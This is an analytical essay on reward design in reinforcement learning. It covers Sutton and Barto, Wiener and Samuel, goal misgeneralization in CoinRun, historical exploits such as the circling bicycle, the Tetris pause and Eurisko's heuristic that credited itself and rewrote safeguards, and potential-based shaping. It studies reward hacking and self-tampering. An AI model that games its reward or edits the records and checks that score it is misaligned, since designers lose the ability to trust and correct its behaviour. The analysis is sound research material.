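Singh, Lewis and colleagues write in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that reward functions "determine the problem the learning agent is trying to solve". They add that the theory and its algorithms do not depend on where the reward signals come from or what they mean. On this account, an agent that maximises a badly chosen reward has correctly solved the problem it was given, and the mistake lies in the choice of reward.

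### What to achieve, not how

The textbook's practical advice follows from the same definition. Since the agent will maximize whatever reward it gets, Sutton and Barto tell designers to reward what they want the agent to achieve, not how they want it done. In their chess example, an agent should earn reward only for winning, not for subgoals such as taking pieces or controlling the center, because it might find a way to take pieces even at the cost of losing.

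Suppose a chess agent receives 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss, and 1 for each piece it captures. It scores 5 if it wins with four captures, but 11 if it loses with twelve. Learning to maximize this score may well make it worse at chess.

The designer may still know something useful about captures. Sutton and Barto suggest putting such knowledge into the agent's initial policy or its initial value function, which estimates the expected return from each position. If the initial value function rates positions with extra pieces highly but the agent keeps losing from them, learning will lower the estimate. But if the designer builds the belief that extra pieces are valuable into the reward, experience won't correct that belief, because the agent uses the reward to correct its policy and value function.

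The distinction between "what" and "how" is less clear than the chess example suggests. In another of their examples, a robot arm earns +1 for each object it picks up and places, minus a small penalty for jerky movement. They also suggest negative rewards for the can-collecting robot when it bumps into things or when somebody yells at it. These penalties concern how the robots work, but a designer may also want smooth movement and a peaceful office. So the advice to leave the method open means leaving open the aspects of it that the designer doesn't care about. That is harder to follow, because an exploit is typically a method that the designer never considered but would have ruled out.

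Exercise 3.7 makes the same point by asking the reader to diagnose why a maze robot never gets faster. The reader is the robot's designer ("You decide to give it a reward of +1"). The learning algorithm could in principle be at fault, for example because it explores too little, but the exercise hints at the reward instead by asking, "Have you effectively communicated to the agent what you want it to achieve?" The hint is right in this case, because even a perfect algorithm would earn no more reward for escaping sooner.

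The word "communicated" is slightly misleading, though, because the maze robot does not treat its reward as evidence of what somebody meant. A person can ask what an unclear instruction was for, but the robot has no misunderstanding to clear up. Later teaching kept the practical advice but dropped the idea of communication. The course notes *Practical RL* tell students that "you get what you pay for", and recommend careful planning, tests on small problems, and tools for visualizing the rewards before training begins.

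### The same dispute in 1960

People argued about the designer's responsibility before reinforcement learning was a field. The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he considered machines that run too fast for people to intervene once started. He wrote that anyone who uses such a machine should first make certain that the purpose they give it is the one "which we really desire".

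Wiener gives the example of a bottle factory programmed to maximize productivity. It may bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. He also describes a learning machine that controls the launch of weapons. It could not learn from real wars, so it would have to learn from a war game. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points even if the country does not survive. In later terms, the game's score is a proxy reward, and winning in this way is an exploit.

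Wiener blamed incomplete communication between two parties that are foreign to each other. But he also thought that people would find it hard to do better, because the designers of learning machines don't effectively understand many of the steps by which the machines reach their conclusions. After 10 to 20 hours of training, checkers programs could already beat the people who had programmed them. Wiener therefore rejected the popular view that a machine can only put out what has been put into it.

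Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written the best-known checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives its central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary intentions derived from these by rules the programmer specified. He thought anyone who believed otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

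Samuel and Wiener disagreed less than this suggests. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes a 1949 essay in which Wiener predicted that machines would do what we ask and "not what we ought to ask them to do". Both men thus believed that a machine's purpose comes from people, but they disagreed about how much control this gives people over the results.

Samuel's case depends on an ambiguity in "put in". If it means that the output follows from the program and its inputs, Samuel was right, and this holds for the bin-tipping robot too. But a programmer can write a program without knowing everything that follows from it, just as someone can write down the axioms of geometry without knowing all the theorems. If "put in" means that the programmer knew or intended the result, the claim is false of the robot. It would be strange to say that a designer who wanted a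 tidy office had a subsidiary intention to have the bin tipped over. Wiener's warning requires only that some results are unforeseen, and that can be true even if every result follows from the program and its inputs.

Samuel's own checkers program used a proxy for winning. According to Sutton and Barto, the program had no explicit reward, but Samuel gave a fixed weight to its advantage in pieces. Its goal was in effect to get ahead in pieces, which usually goes with winning in checkers. Wiener noted that checkers programs of the time were clumsy at finishing off an opponent. He attributed this to their using the same strategy throughout, even though the main problem with few pieces left is getting into position rather than attacking. One would expect this weakness from a proxy that works well for most of the game and less well at the end.

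### The argument step by step

Put together, the passages from the textbook and from Singh and colleagues suggest an argument with three premises:

1. Some reward function expresses the designer's goal.
2. The designer sets the reward.
3. The learning algorithm finds the behaviour that the reward favours.

If the agent ends up doing something unwanted, it follows that the reward favoured this behaviour and that the designer could have set a better reward.

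The premise that a suitable reward exists is false for goals that violate the axioms in the previous section. Even for these goals, if the algorithm finds whatever the reward favours, unwanted behaviour shows that the reward favoured it. But telling the designer to write a better reward is useless if none exists.

The premise that the designer sets the reward is true in the simplest cases, but a formula is only part of what produces the reward. A reward of one point for each can in the bin also needs a sensor to count the cans, and a reward based on a passenger's approval needs the passenger. Different people may write the formula, install the sensor and give the approval, so "the designer" often has to mean a whole team.

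### Does the reward belong in the outside world?

One objection is that placing the reward in the environment is a modelling mistake. The usual diagram of reinforcement learning has one box for the agent and one for the environment, with the state and the reward both coming from the environment. But a person, not the office, decided that picking up a can is worth 1 and a rescue −3. The diagram leaves out that person and presents their judgement as if it were a fact about the office, like the weight of the can.

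Singh and colleagues call the standard picture "seriously misleading" for animals. Psychologists use "reward" for things such as food, whereas the signals that reinforcement learning calls rewards correspond to the activity of neurons in the brain. A meal also affects a hungry animal differently from a full one. Singh and colleagues therefore divide the environment into an external part and an internal part that includes the animal's own body and produces all of its reward signals.

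They say that this does not materially change the framework, and mathematically that seems right, because the learning component still receives a number that it can't set for itself. But the source of that number matters when assigning fault. An animal's reward signals come from evolution, so no designer is to blame if a taste for sugar now harms its health. The can-collecting robot's reward came from a person, and a better diagram would show that person. The objection is therefore a fair criticism of the diagram, but it makes the designer's responsibility for the reward clearer.

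The reward hypothesis helps explain why researchers paid less attention to the agent. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, by Abel and colleagues, uses the term "environment spotlight" for the field's tendency to model environments rather than agents. If the agent is just whatever maximizes the reward, there is little to say about how it might go wrong, so a researcher who gets a surprising result will naturally look elsewhere for the cause.

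### The same reward in a different environment

Even with a perfect algorithm, the best behaviour depends on the environment as well as the reward. The bin-tipping robot had a return of 5 from cheating and 2 from honest work. Suppose the designer keeps the same reward but fits the bin with a latch that takes eight steps to open and a one-way flap that still lets cans in. A round of tipping and refilling now takes ten steps instead of two, which gives an average of 0.1 points per step and a return of 0.1/0.1 = 1. Honest work is now the better policy. Any latch that makes the round longer than the five steps honest work needs per can would have the same effect.

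The unwanted behaviour therefore resulted from the reward and the environment together, and the designer could have repaired either. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour and represents the work of more than 100 researchers, uses a similar division. In some cases, a system games its training signal by satisfying the letter of the task without solving it. A hypothetical example is a cleaning robot that has to minimize visible clutter and puts everything into the wrong cabinets. In other cases, a system breaks the intended constraints of its training environment and does something its developers thought impossible.

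Sometimes the environment is clearly the part to repair. Suppose a simulated robot earns reward for moving forward, and an error in the physics code flings it across the room whenever it pushes a foot into the floor. The designer does want the robot to move forward, and no real robot could move this way, so the designer should correct the physics. A penalty for pushing a foot into the floor might also stop the behaviour, but the simulator would still be inaccurate, and the robot could exploit it in some other way.

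Dharna and colleagues describe their categories as somewhat overlapping, and the bin is an example. A designer could say that the bin was too easy to open or that the reward was too easy to earn, and the only basis for choosing is which repair is easier and less likely to cause new problems. A designer who assumes that every exploit is a flaw in the reward may keep adding penalties when a latch would be simpler.

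A defender of the designer's-error view can reply that the designer usually chooses the environment as well. That is often true, which is why the view covers mistakes in the task set-up as well as in the reward, and leaves only the learning algorithm free of blame.

### Can the algorithm be at fault?

The best evidence for not blaming the algorithm is that the same process produces both successes and exploits. Dharna and colleagues describe Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players learn to make this kind of move only on the third or fourth line of the board, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. David Silver, one of the program's creators, recalled that some people thought the operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and professionals have since learned from it. AlphaGo was searching for ways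 to win, which was what its designers wanted. If they had wanted something other than a win, an equally inventive search might have produced an exploit.

The algorithm still affects whether a loophole is exploited. If the can-collecting robot explored so little that it never tried tipping out the bin, it would not discover that this would increase its reward. A weaker algorithm would have kept the office tidier with the same reward and the same bin. People don't blame the stronger algorithm because it is meant to find high returns, and it did. That judgement depends on what algorithms are for, as well as on what caused the behaviour.

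The best reward can also depend on the algorithm. Singh and colleagues separate the reward, from which an agent learns, from a fitness function, which scores the whole history of the agent's life. In biology, fitness would stand for reproductive success, but an engineer could use the same method with the designer's objective in its place. If the agent A learns from the reward r in environments drawn from some distribution, its best reward is

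r* = the r that maximizes the expected fitness of A's history.

Because the definition includes the agent, A, two agents with different abilities can need different rewards for the same objective. In two computational experiments, Singh and colleagues found that the best reward may favour activities that are not part of the objective, much as evolution made exploration pleasant for animals because it tended to benefit them later. This complicates the advice to reward only what one wants achieved. Calling a reward wrong is also sometimes incomplete without saying which learner it is wrong for, because it may suit another.

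### When the reward was right

The premise that the algorithm finds what the reward favours can also fail in a way that looks like a reward error. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first explicit demonstrations of *goal misgeneralization*, which it defines as an agent keeping its abilities in unfamiliar situations but pursuing the wrong goal.

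Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the reward. In the training levels the coin was always at the far right, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then put the coin at random positions, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end, still dodging enemies competently. Sometimes it bumped into the coin by accident. The researchers examined the trained network and found that it responded much more strongly to the wall at the end of the level than to the coin.

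During training, "get the coin" and "run to the right-hand end" earned the same reward, so the agent could not learn the difference from the reward. A larger reward would not have helped, because making the coin worth ten times as much would also have made running to the end worth ten times as much. The web page *Goal Misgeneralization*, whose subtitle says that correct specifications "aren't enough for correct goals", describes a version of CoinRun in which experimenters can vary the range of coin positions during training as well as testing. Varying the positions in training separates the two goals without changing the rule for giving reward.

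Two other experiments had a similar result. One agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and it kept heading for that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening the chests, but it learned to pursue the keys for their own sake. It had adopted a means as its goal, the mistake that the textbook tells chess programmers to avoid, even though its designers had rewarded only the end.

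The CoinRun agent misses the coin and earns little reward in the new levels, so it is not using a loophole. Goal misgeneralization therefore refutes the broader inference that bad behaviour implies a bad reward, but not the claim that exploits come from mistakes in the reward or the set-up. Someone who watches only the new levels might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the designer had rewarded the agent for running to the right.

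The designer's-error view could still count the choice of training levels as the designer's mistake. This is partly fair, since somebody did put every coin in the same place. But which of the two goals the agent learned also depended on the network and on how it learned, and a different algorithm might have produced an agent that pursued the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares the problem to supervised learning, where a model can rely on an unreliable feature that happened to predict the right answer in training. Supervised learning researchers usually treat this as a problem with the learning method as well as the data.

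"Malfunctioned" is too strong a word for what the CoinRun algorithm did, because it had no information about which goal was the right one. Still, a better algorithm might have detected that its training fitted two goals and sought more information, so the algorithm could have been improved. If the defender insists that choosing the algorithm was also the designer's responsibility, every possible failure counts as the designer's error, and the view no longer helps anyone decide what to repair.

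### Cause, correctable bug and negligence

"The designer's error" can mean that the designer's choice was a *cause* of the result, that the set-up contained a *bug* the designer could fix, or that the designer was *negligent*, taking less care than people could reasonably expect.

The bin-tipping robot fits the first description, because it would not have tipped out the bin if the reward had been different. A different bin or a less thorough algorithm would also have prevented the tipping, however. The robot fits the second description too, because subtracting a point for each can tipped out removes this exploit. The repair was easy to find once somebody had seen the tipping, since they then knew exactly what to penalize, but that is little evidence that it would have been easy to find beforehand.

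The argument from the reward hypothesis cannot establish negligence, because none of its premises concerns what the designer knew or could have found out, or how burdensome a further check would have been. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) makes a similar distinction using an automated car factory where a person only has to press a button to start each production cycle. That person is responsible for the cars if the robots build them as planned, but it may be too much to hold the person entirely responsible if the robots depart from the plan in a way that he or she could neither foresee nor control. The comparison is a little generous to reward designers, who have more influence over the outcome than someone who presses a button, but the point about foresight applies to both.

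Wiener did accuse people of something like negligence. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener called the danger from computers "essentially intellectual laziness", because people had not taken the trouble to learn what machines can and cannot do. The complaint may have been fair, but it needs evidence about how people behaved, which no theorem about rewards can provide. Wiener's own article gives a reason for leniency, since people may not understand how a machine performed its task until long after it has finished.

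The advice to specify what the agent should achieve, and not how, makes loopholes even harder to foresee. A designer who follows it leaves the method to the agent, often because nobody knows a good one, and so cannot check in advance every method the agent might find. Some mistakes can be caught without such a check, and missing them looks careless. The maze designer could have worked out on paper that all escapes earn the same return, and the textbook warns against rewarding a chess program for captures. Failing to predict a trick that no one had seen before seems less careless, especially in a field that uses learning algorithms partly because they find moves like Move 37.

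## How did researchers before 2015 explain the exploits they saw?

Researchers who described exploits before 2015 mostly blamed the reward, though some blamed the simulator. They generally treated an exploit as a mistake to fix while working on something else. The best-known cases involve a simulated bicycle, a soccer player, a program that invented its own rules of thumb, virtual creatures, and a program that played Nintendo games.

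### Bonuses for progress

An agent that earns reward only at a distant goal may fail thousands of times before it first gets there, and until then it has little to learn from. Researchers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way. They call this *shaping*, a term from the psychology of animal training.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point. They explained that "such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function", an early name for the reward function.

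The bicycle, when ridden in a circle, approaches a distant goal for half of each lap and retreats from it for the other half. If the reward is proportional to the distance gained, with no penalty for retreating, a lap with a radius of 20 meters earns credit for 40 meters of approach. The agent can keep collecting this credit for as long as it stays upright, much like the boat in a racing game that became the standard example in 2016.

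Toryn Klassen's 2016 lecture slides on a paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the problem to a row of positions with the goal at the right-hand end. Each move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. A bonus of 3 for every move to the right raises that move's reward from −1 to +2. A move to the right and back then earns 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent can always increase its return by making one more round trip before it finishes. If each move to the left also loses 3, the round trip has a total reward of −2, as it did without the bonus. The bicycle case helped motivate the theorem in which Ng and colleagues worked out which bonuses are safe.

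Randløv and Alstrøm blamed the circling on their own choice of reward. Their explanation is convincing because it accounts for the circles without assuming any defect in the learning. But they mentioned the circling only in passing, in a paper about using shaping to get an agent to learn a difficult task at all.

The 1999 paper with the theorem also describes a soccer-playing agent built by David Andre and Astro Teller. Possession matters in soccer, so the agent earned a reward for touching the ball. It learned to stay beside the ball and touch it over and over.

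*Evolving Team Darwin United* (Andre and Teller, 1999) describes the team they entered in the 1998 RoboCup, a robot soccer competition with a simulation league. The paper doesn't mention this episode, but such behaviour would have gained very little under the scoring system it describes. Andre and Teller used genetic programming, which keeps the better-scoring programs in a population and makes new ones by combining and altering them. Programs earned credit for getting near the ball, kicking it, keeping it out of their own half, moving, scoring goals and winning, in increasing order of importance. Kicking could change the score by at most 0.01 points per player, whereas a win was worth 20 points more than a tie, so no amount of kicking could make up for a missed win.

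The small scores still mattered early in evolution, when no team could score a goal and little else separated the programs. Andre and Teller dealt with this stage partly by making teams pass a series of tests. The first was to score on an empty field within 30 seconds, which a team that only hovered around the ball would fail. They don't say whether they added the tests in response to the ball-touching agent.

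Andre and Teller cited earlier work on evolving electronic circuits for the view that specifying complex behaviour is much easier than writing a program to produce it. That may well be true, but the ball-touching agent suggests that specifying behaviour is still hard to get right.

In 1994, Maja Matarić recommended giving robots intermediate rewards. Matarić argued that standard reinforcement learning performs poorly on real robots, which have several goals at once and noisy sensors, and that designers should use their knowledge of the task to speed up learning. Matarić combined rewards for several kinds of events with "progress estimators", which measure whether a robot is getting closer to its current goal, and tested the method on a group of mobile robots that learned to forage. Sutton and Barto gave nearly the opposite advice, which was to reward only the final result. Both approaches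 make sense, because rewards for progress are more likely to have loopholes but also more likely to teach a robot something in the limited time it can run.

Matarić was dealing with slow learning rather than cheating, and the two problems push a designer toward opposite choices. Designers had no standard procedure for balancing them. In 2006, Matignon, Laurent and Piat still observed that "no precise rules exist" for choosing a reward function correctly. Without such rules, it is hard to call a designer careless, even if the mistake is obvious once the bicycle starts circling.

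### A heuristic that took credit for others' work

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote Eurisko, a program that used *heuristics*, or rules of thumb for finding promising ideas. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, blamed the failure of an earlier program, AM, on its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. His remedy was to have Eurisko explore heuristics as one more field, so its heuristics could create and modify other heuristics.

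The journalist George Johnson explains Eurisko's scoring in the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*. Every concept had a "Worth" of up to 1,000 and a "My Creator" slot that recorded its origin. When Eurisko designed fleets for the space-combat game Traveller, the Worth of the energy gun fell from 500 to 100 as the weapon proved less useful than others. At first all the creator slots contained Lenat's name, but the names of heuristics gradually replaced it.

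Lenat noticed that the Worth of one new heuristic kept rising, although the heuristic did nothing useful. It looked for new concepts with a high Worth and entered its own name as their creator. Heuristics gained credit for the concepts they had created, so this one appeared to be among the best in the system.

The mistake was to let the heuristics edit the records that determined their credit. Sutton and Barto's requirement that an agent must not be able to set its own reward excludes this. The rule of giving credit to heuristics that produce good ideas was sensible, and changing the amount of credit would not have helped. Lenat found the cheating hard to prevent because the heuristics could also rewrite any safeguard, so he finally put a small part of the program's code beyond their reach. Like a latch on the can-collecting robot's bin, this fix restricted what the program could tamper with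 and left the reward unchanged.

### Pausing Tetris to avoid losing

The Tetris case comes from a paper for SIGBOVIK, a humorous computer science conference held around April Fools' Day, but the program was real. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a way to play Nintendo games automatically without programming in their rules.

Murphy briefly recorded himself playing a game. The program then searched the console's 2,048 bytes of memory for values that tended to rise during the recording, such as the score or Mario's position. It combined them into ordered lists in which earlier values take priority. For example, going from World 1-4 to World 2-1 lowers the level number, but it counts as progress because the world number comes first. The program then looked for button presses that would make these lists go up. It used a simulated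 console, so it could try a sequence, check the result and return to where it had been.

The lists serve as a proxy reward, although this is not reinforcement learning in the textbook's sense, because the program searches afresh in each situation instead of learning a policy. Nobody wrote the proxy by hand; Murphy supplied the assumption that winning always means some value going up, and the program derived the lists from the recording.

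In Tetris, the program stacked pieces badly and completed no lines. Murphy thought this was probably because the game gives a few points for each piece placed, which rewards dropping pieces quickly over packing them well. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, the program paused it and never resumed.

The program could pause because it built its moves from short chunks of Murphy's input, and Murphy had pressed the Start button to get through the menus. Murphy suggested that pausing another game, Bubble Bobble, probably registered as modest progress because values such as the position in the music kept rising. The same explanation fits Tetris, where placing the last piece would have ended the game, while pausing brought a small gain at every step.

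Murphy could have removed the Start button from the available moves but was reluctant to, because pausing was useful in Bubble Bobble. In that game, the program paused for about a thousand frames (roughly 17 seconds of play) while it discarded one plan after another. When it found a good one, it resumed and killed three monsters in quick succession. Murphy left the "start button problem" for future work and suggested letting the program skip a turn instead. The Tetris pause is hard to call a bug because pausing, under much the same objective, produced good play in Bubble Bobble.

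Another failure led Murphy to change the search instead of the objective. Plans to press no buttons at all sometimes took over, because the objective included frame counters and the music position, which rise while a player waits. Someone who knew the game could have deleted those values from the objective, but Murphy wanted a method that needed no such knowledge. He limited how strongly the program could favour any one sequence of buttons, and kept some plans completely random.

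Murphy's most informative mistake was in the code that weighted the lists. A list's weight was supposed to be its value at the end of the recording minus its value at the start, on a scale from 0 to 1, with negative weights set to 0. The code in effect left out the subtraction. A list that fell from 0.9 to 0.2 should have received a weight of 0, since 0.2 − 0.9 is negative, but it received 0.2.

Before noticing the error, Murphy had spent about six weekends and thousands of hours of computing time trying to get Mario through one difficult part of the second level. Mario would jump onto a ledge for its four coins and stay there until time ran out. After Murphy corrected the error, Mario collected the coins, jumped down and finished the level. Murphy concluded that the objectives needed more work than the search. This is good evidence for checking the reward before blaming the algorithm, but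 it comes from only a few runs, and the error was a slip in the code, not a misjudgement about what to reward.

Even then, Mario jumped straight into a pit at the start of the next level. Murphy guessed that the program had few better options, that losing one screen of progress was a small setback, and that the objective didn't include the number of lives. In this explanation, both the search and the objective were at fault.

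### Mistakes in the simulated world

Murphy was pleased when the program exploited a mistake in the game itself. In Super Mario Bros., Mario defeats a Goomba, a mushroom-shaped enemy, by landing on it. The game counts any contact while Mario is moving downward as a landing, even if the enemy is above him. In one run, Mario bounced off a Goomba, hit another from below just as he began to fall, and got a second bounce that carried him onto a platform he could not otherwise have reached. Murphy listed such tricks among the method's attractions. The intended objective was to get through the game, and the extra bounce got Mario further.

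In *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994), the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved the bodies and control systems of creatures made of blocks, selecting them for abilities such as swimming and walking. A creature judged by its speed on land can score well by falling over. Sims prevented this by letting each creature settle to a stable height before measuring its speed. Falling over is physically realistic, so the problem was in what Sims measured.

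Sims attributed another kind of exploit to errors in the simulated physics. He wrote that if these errors let a creature gain energy from nowhere, evolution will inevitably find and use them, and that even rounding errors can be enough. He called this a lazy and often amusing way to debug a physics program, though not the most practical one.

Andre and Teller also expected the simulated world to differ from the intended one. They listed burdens that an automatic method could remove from human programmers, including learning how the soccer simulator actually works rather than how it ought to work. Learning the simulator's quirks helps a program in a competition held inside the simulator, but is a liability for a robot that will later leave it.

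### How the explanations compare

| Case | What earned a high score | What happened | Explanation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle, 1998 | Riding towards the goal | It rode in circles | No penalty for riding away | The explanation implies a matching penalty |
| Soccer agent, reported 1999 | Touching the ball | It stayed by the ball and kept touching it | The bonus for touching | None recorded by Andre and Teller |
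| Eurisko, 1983 | Creating valuable concepts | A heuristic claimed others' creations | Heuristics could edit the records | Protected code |
| Virtual creatures, 1994 | Speed on land | Falling over counted as speed | The way of measuring speed | Letting creatures settle first |
| Tetris, 2013 | Rising values in memory | It paused forever | The objective and the Start button | None; Murphy left it open |

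The reward or its measurement mainly explains the exploits by the bicycle, the soccer agent and the falling creatures, and partly explains the one in Tetris. Eurisko's rule for giving credit was reasonable, but its records were unprotected. Sims blamed the simulator for a separate set of exploits. Nobody in these five cases concluded that the search or learning method was defective for finding the loophole, although Murphy changed his search to stop the program from waiting.

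The exploits were all incidental to the work that produced them. Randløv and Alstrøm were studying shaping, Lenat discovery, and Sims was making animated creatures. Murphy gave exploits the most space, partly because they were funny. The soccer agent was more important in someone else's paper than in its builders' own account.

Sims came closest to treating exploits as a general property of optimization, predicting that creatures evolved in a faulty simulator would "inevitably" exploit its errors. But Sims applied this to errors in physics and concluded that simulations should be more accurate. The same reasoning applies to rewards, since selection strong enough to find a rounding error can probably also find a missing penalty. Lenat's trouble with safeguards also suggests that the problem is general, because a heuristic that could rewrite safeguards could get around each new one. None of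 these researchers set out to measure how often exploits occur or whether a better optimizer finds more of them.

### What so few cases can show

Later researchers kept retelling these five cases because they are short, clear and amusing, so they are not a representative sample. Loopholes that need a long explanation are less likely to be retold. Dharna and colleagues say that researchers seldom document such behaviour formally and mostly pass it on as anecdotes. Of the 26 accounts they collected, the scientists involved documented 16 for the first time. Stories from evolutionary computation also circulated mostly by word of mouth until Joel Lehman and colleagues published a collection in 2020.

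The cases show that exploits occurred in several different kinds of system, and that some researchers understood the cause well by the 1980s and 1990s. They do not show how common exploits were, because nobody recorded how many experiments had none. They also leave open what most researchers believed, since someone who fixed a reward in an afternoon had little reason to report it.

Lists of exploits are also a biased sample of unwanted behaviour. Every exploit scores well by definition, so the explanation will almost always involve the score. When an agent behaves badly and also scores badly, researchers treat it as a failure to learn and leave it off the list. Counting how often researchers blamed the reward for the listed exploits will therefore make the designer's-error view look stronger than it would if all unwanted behaviour were counted.

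## Did blaming the reward function hold research back or start it?

Blaming the reward function started much research on how to choose rewards, but very little on exploits themselves. Before 2015, researchers proved which bonuses are safe to add, inferred rewards from people's behaviour, and used computers to search for the rewards that best served a designer. Hardly anybody measured how often agents exploit loopholes, or which agents do it most. It is harder to say whether the designer's-error view caused that gap, because agents were also weak then and their mistakes did little harm.

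### Adjusting the reward and trying again

The argument that this view held research back rests on how designers worked. Sutton and Barto write in the 2018 edition of their textbook that designers often find a reward by "informal trial-and-error search". If the agent learns nothing, learns too slowly or learns the wrong thing, the designer changes the reward and runs the agent again. Designers who work this way treat an exploit like slow learning, as another reason to adjust the reward, and it seldom seems worth writing about.

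Abbeel and Ng had described the same practice 14 years earlier in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). They wrote that designers often "manually tweaked" the reward until they got the behaviour they wanted. Their evidence was informal, from conversations with engineers in industry and their own work on several robots, but it agrees with the textbook.

Exploits were also openly discussed. In their general AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describe a vacuum-cleaning robot that earns reward for the dirt it picks up, so it keeps dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. They sensibly conclude that designers should reward a clean floor. Students learned about the exploit as a mistake to avoid and were given no reason to think there was more to find out.

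In *The Optimal Reward Problem*, a doctoral thesis on designing rewards, Sorg (2011) also recognized that designers often build an agent that achieves its stated goals, only to discover that they stated the goals poorly. For example, a self-driving car may drive on the shoulder because nobody told it not to. Sorg then set this problem aside by assuming that designers understand their own preferences. That was a reasonable way to limit a thesis, and other people were working on how to elicit preferences, but it shows that even a specialist in rewards could describe exploits accurately and then study something else.

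The same part of Sutton and Barto's textbook also supports the opposite reading. After describing trial and error, they discuss improving on it by inferring the reward from an expert's behaviour or by automating the search for a good one. Researchers were studying both methods by 2010, and an earlier result had explained what went wrong with the bicycle and the soccer agent.

### Bonuses that cannot be farmed

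The bicycle that circled and the soccer agent that kept touching the ball both collected a bonus repeatedly without making progress. Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 paper on shaping identifies the bonuses that make this impossible. The designer first chooses a *potential function* Φ, which assigns a number to each state, such as minus the distance to the goal. For a step from state s to state s′, the agent then receives its ordinary reward plus the bonus

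F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. Its discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

In this telescoping sum, each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. In a task that never ends, γⁿ shrinks towards 0, and if the potentials are bounded, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent starts but not on what it does. The bonus therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy without the bonus is still the best with it. Nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal, because Ng and colleagues' identity holds for every policy.

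If the task ends, the designer should set the potential of the final state to 0. In the earlier chess example, the reward for captures made some losses score higher than wins. The designer can instead let Φ be the number of pieces captured so far and reset it to 0 when the game ends. Without discounting, the agent still gains a point for each capture but loses all of these points on the last move, so a loss is worth −1 and a win 1.

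A potential-based bonus gives an agent no net reward for circling. For example, an agent starts five steps from its goal, takes two steps nearer and then two steps away, with no discounting. If it receives 1 for each step nearer and nothing for a step away, it gains 2 from every loop. With a potential-based bonus where Φ is minus the distance, it receives 1 for each step nearer and loses 1 for each step away, so the loop adds nothing.

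| Step | Distance to goal | Bonus for approaching | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 to 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 to 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 to 4 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 to 5 | 0 | −1 |
| Whole lap | back to 5 | 2 | 0 |

The bonus for approaching adds 2 per lap, so a hundred laps earn 200, while the potential-based bonus adds up to 0 over any number of laps.

With discounting (γ = 0.9), the first lap brings a potential-based bonus of about 1.72. This doesn't create a new loophole, because the agent would get the same total bonus by circling forever as by going straight to the goal. Both policies start from a state with a potential of −5, so both bring a total bonus of 5.

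Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that the condition is necessary, in the sense that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, may lead to worse policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. If there is no discounting and two routes between the same two states earn different total bonuses, someone can construct a task where the route with the smaller bonus is slightly better but the bonus makes the agent choose the other one. To rule this out, every route between the same two states must earn the same total bonus. Such a bonus is always a difference in potential, because Φ of a state can be defined as the total bonus for getting there from a fixed starting point.

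A bonus that fails the condition can therefore still be harmless in a particular task. In the corridor where every move loses 1 point, a designer who adds less than 2 points for each move towards the goal creates no loophole, since a step forward and back still loses points. But the designer has to know the penalty for a move to work this out. A potential-based bonus is safe even if the designer knows nothing else about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by characterizing all the changes to a reward that preserve a given task's optimal policies.

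The theorem also reconciles Matarić's advice to reward robots for progress with Sutton and Barto's advice to put knowledge about how to make progress into the initial value function. Sorg reports that Eric Wiewiora proved in 2003 that, for a large class of learning agents, every potential-based bonus has the same effect on behaviour as some choice of initial value function, so rewarding progress with such a bonus is equivalent to following Sutton and Barto's advice.

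Here blaming the reward was productive. Randløv and Alstrøm had traced one bicycle agent's behavior to a missing penalty, and the theorem explained a whole class of such exploits and how to prevent them. The theorem also made shaping more useful. In one experiment, an agent had to cross a grid on which each move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. The agent learned substantially faster with a potential equal to minus the estimated number of steps to the goal.

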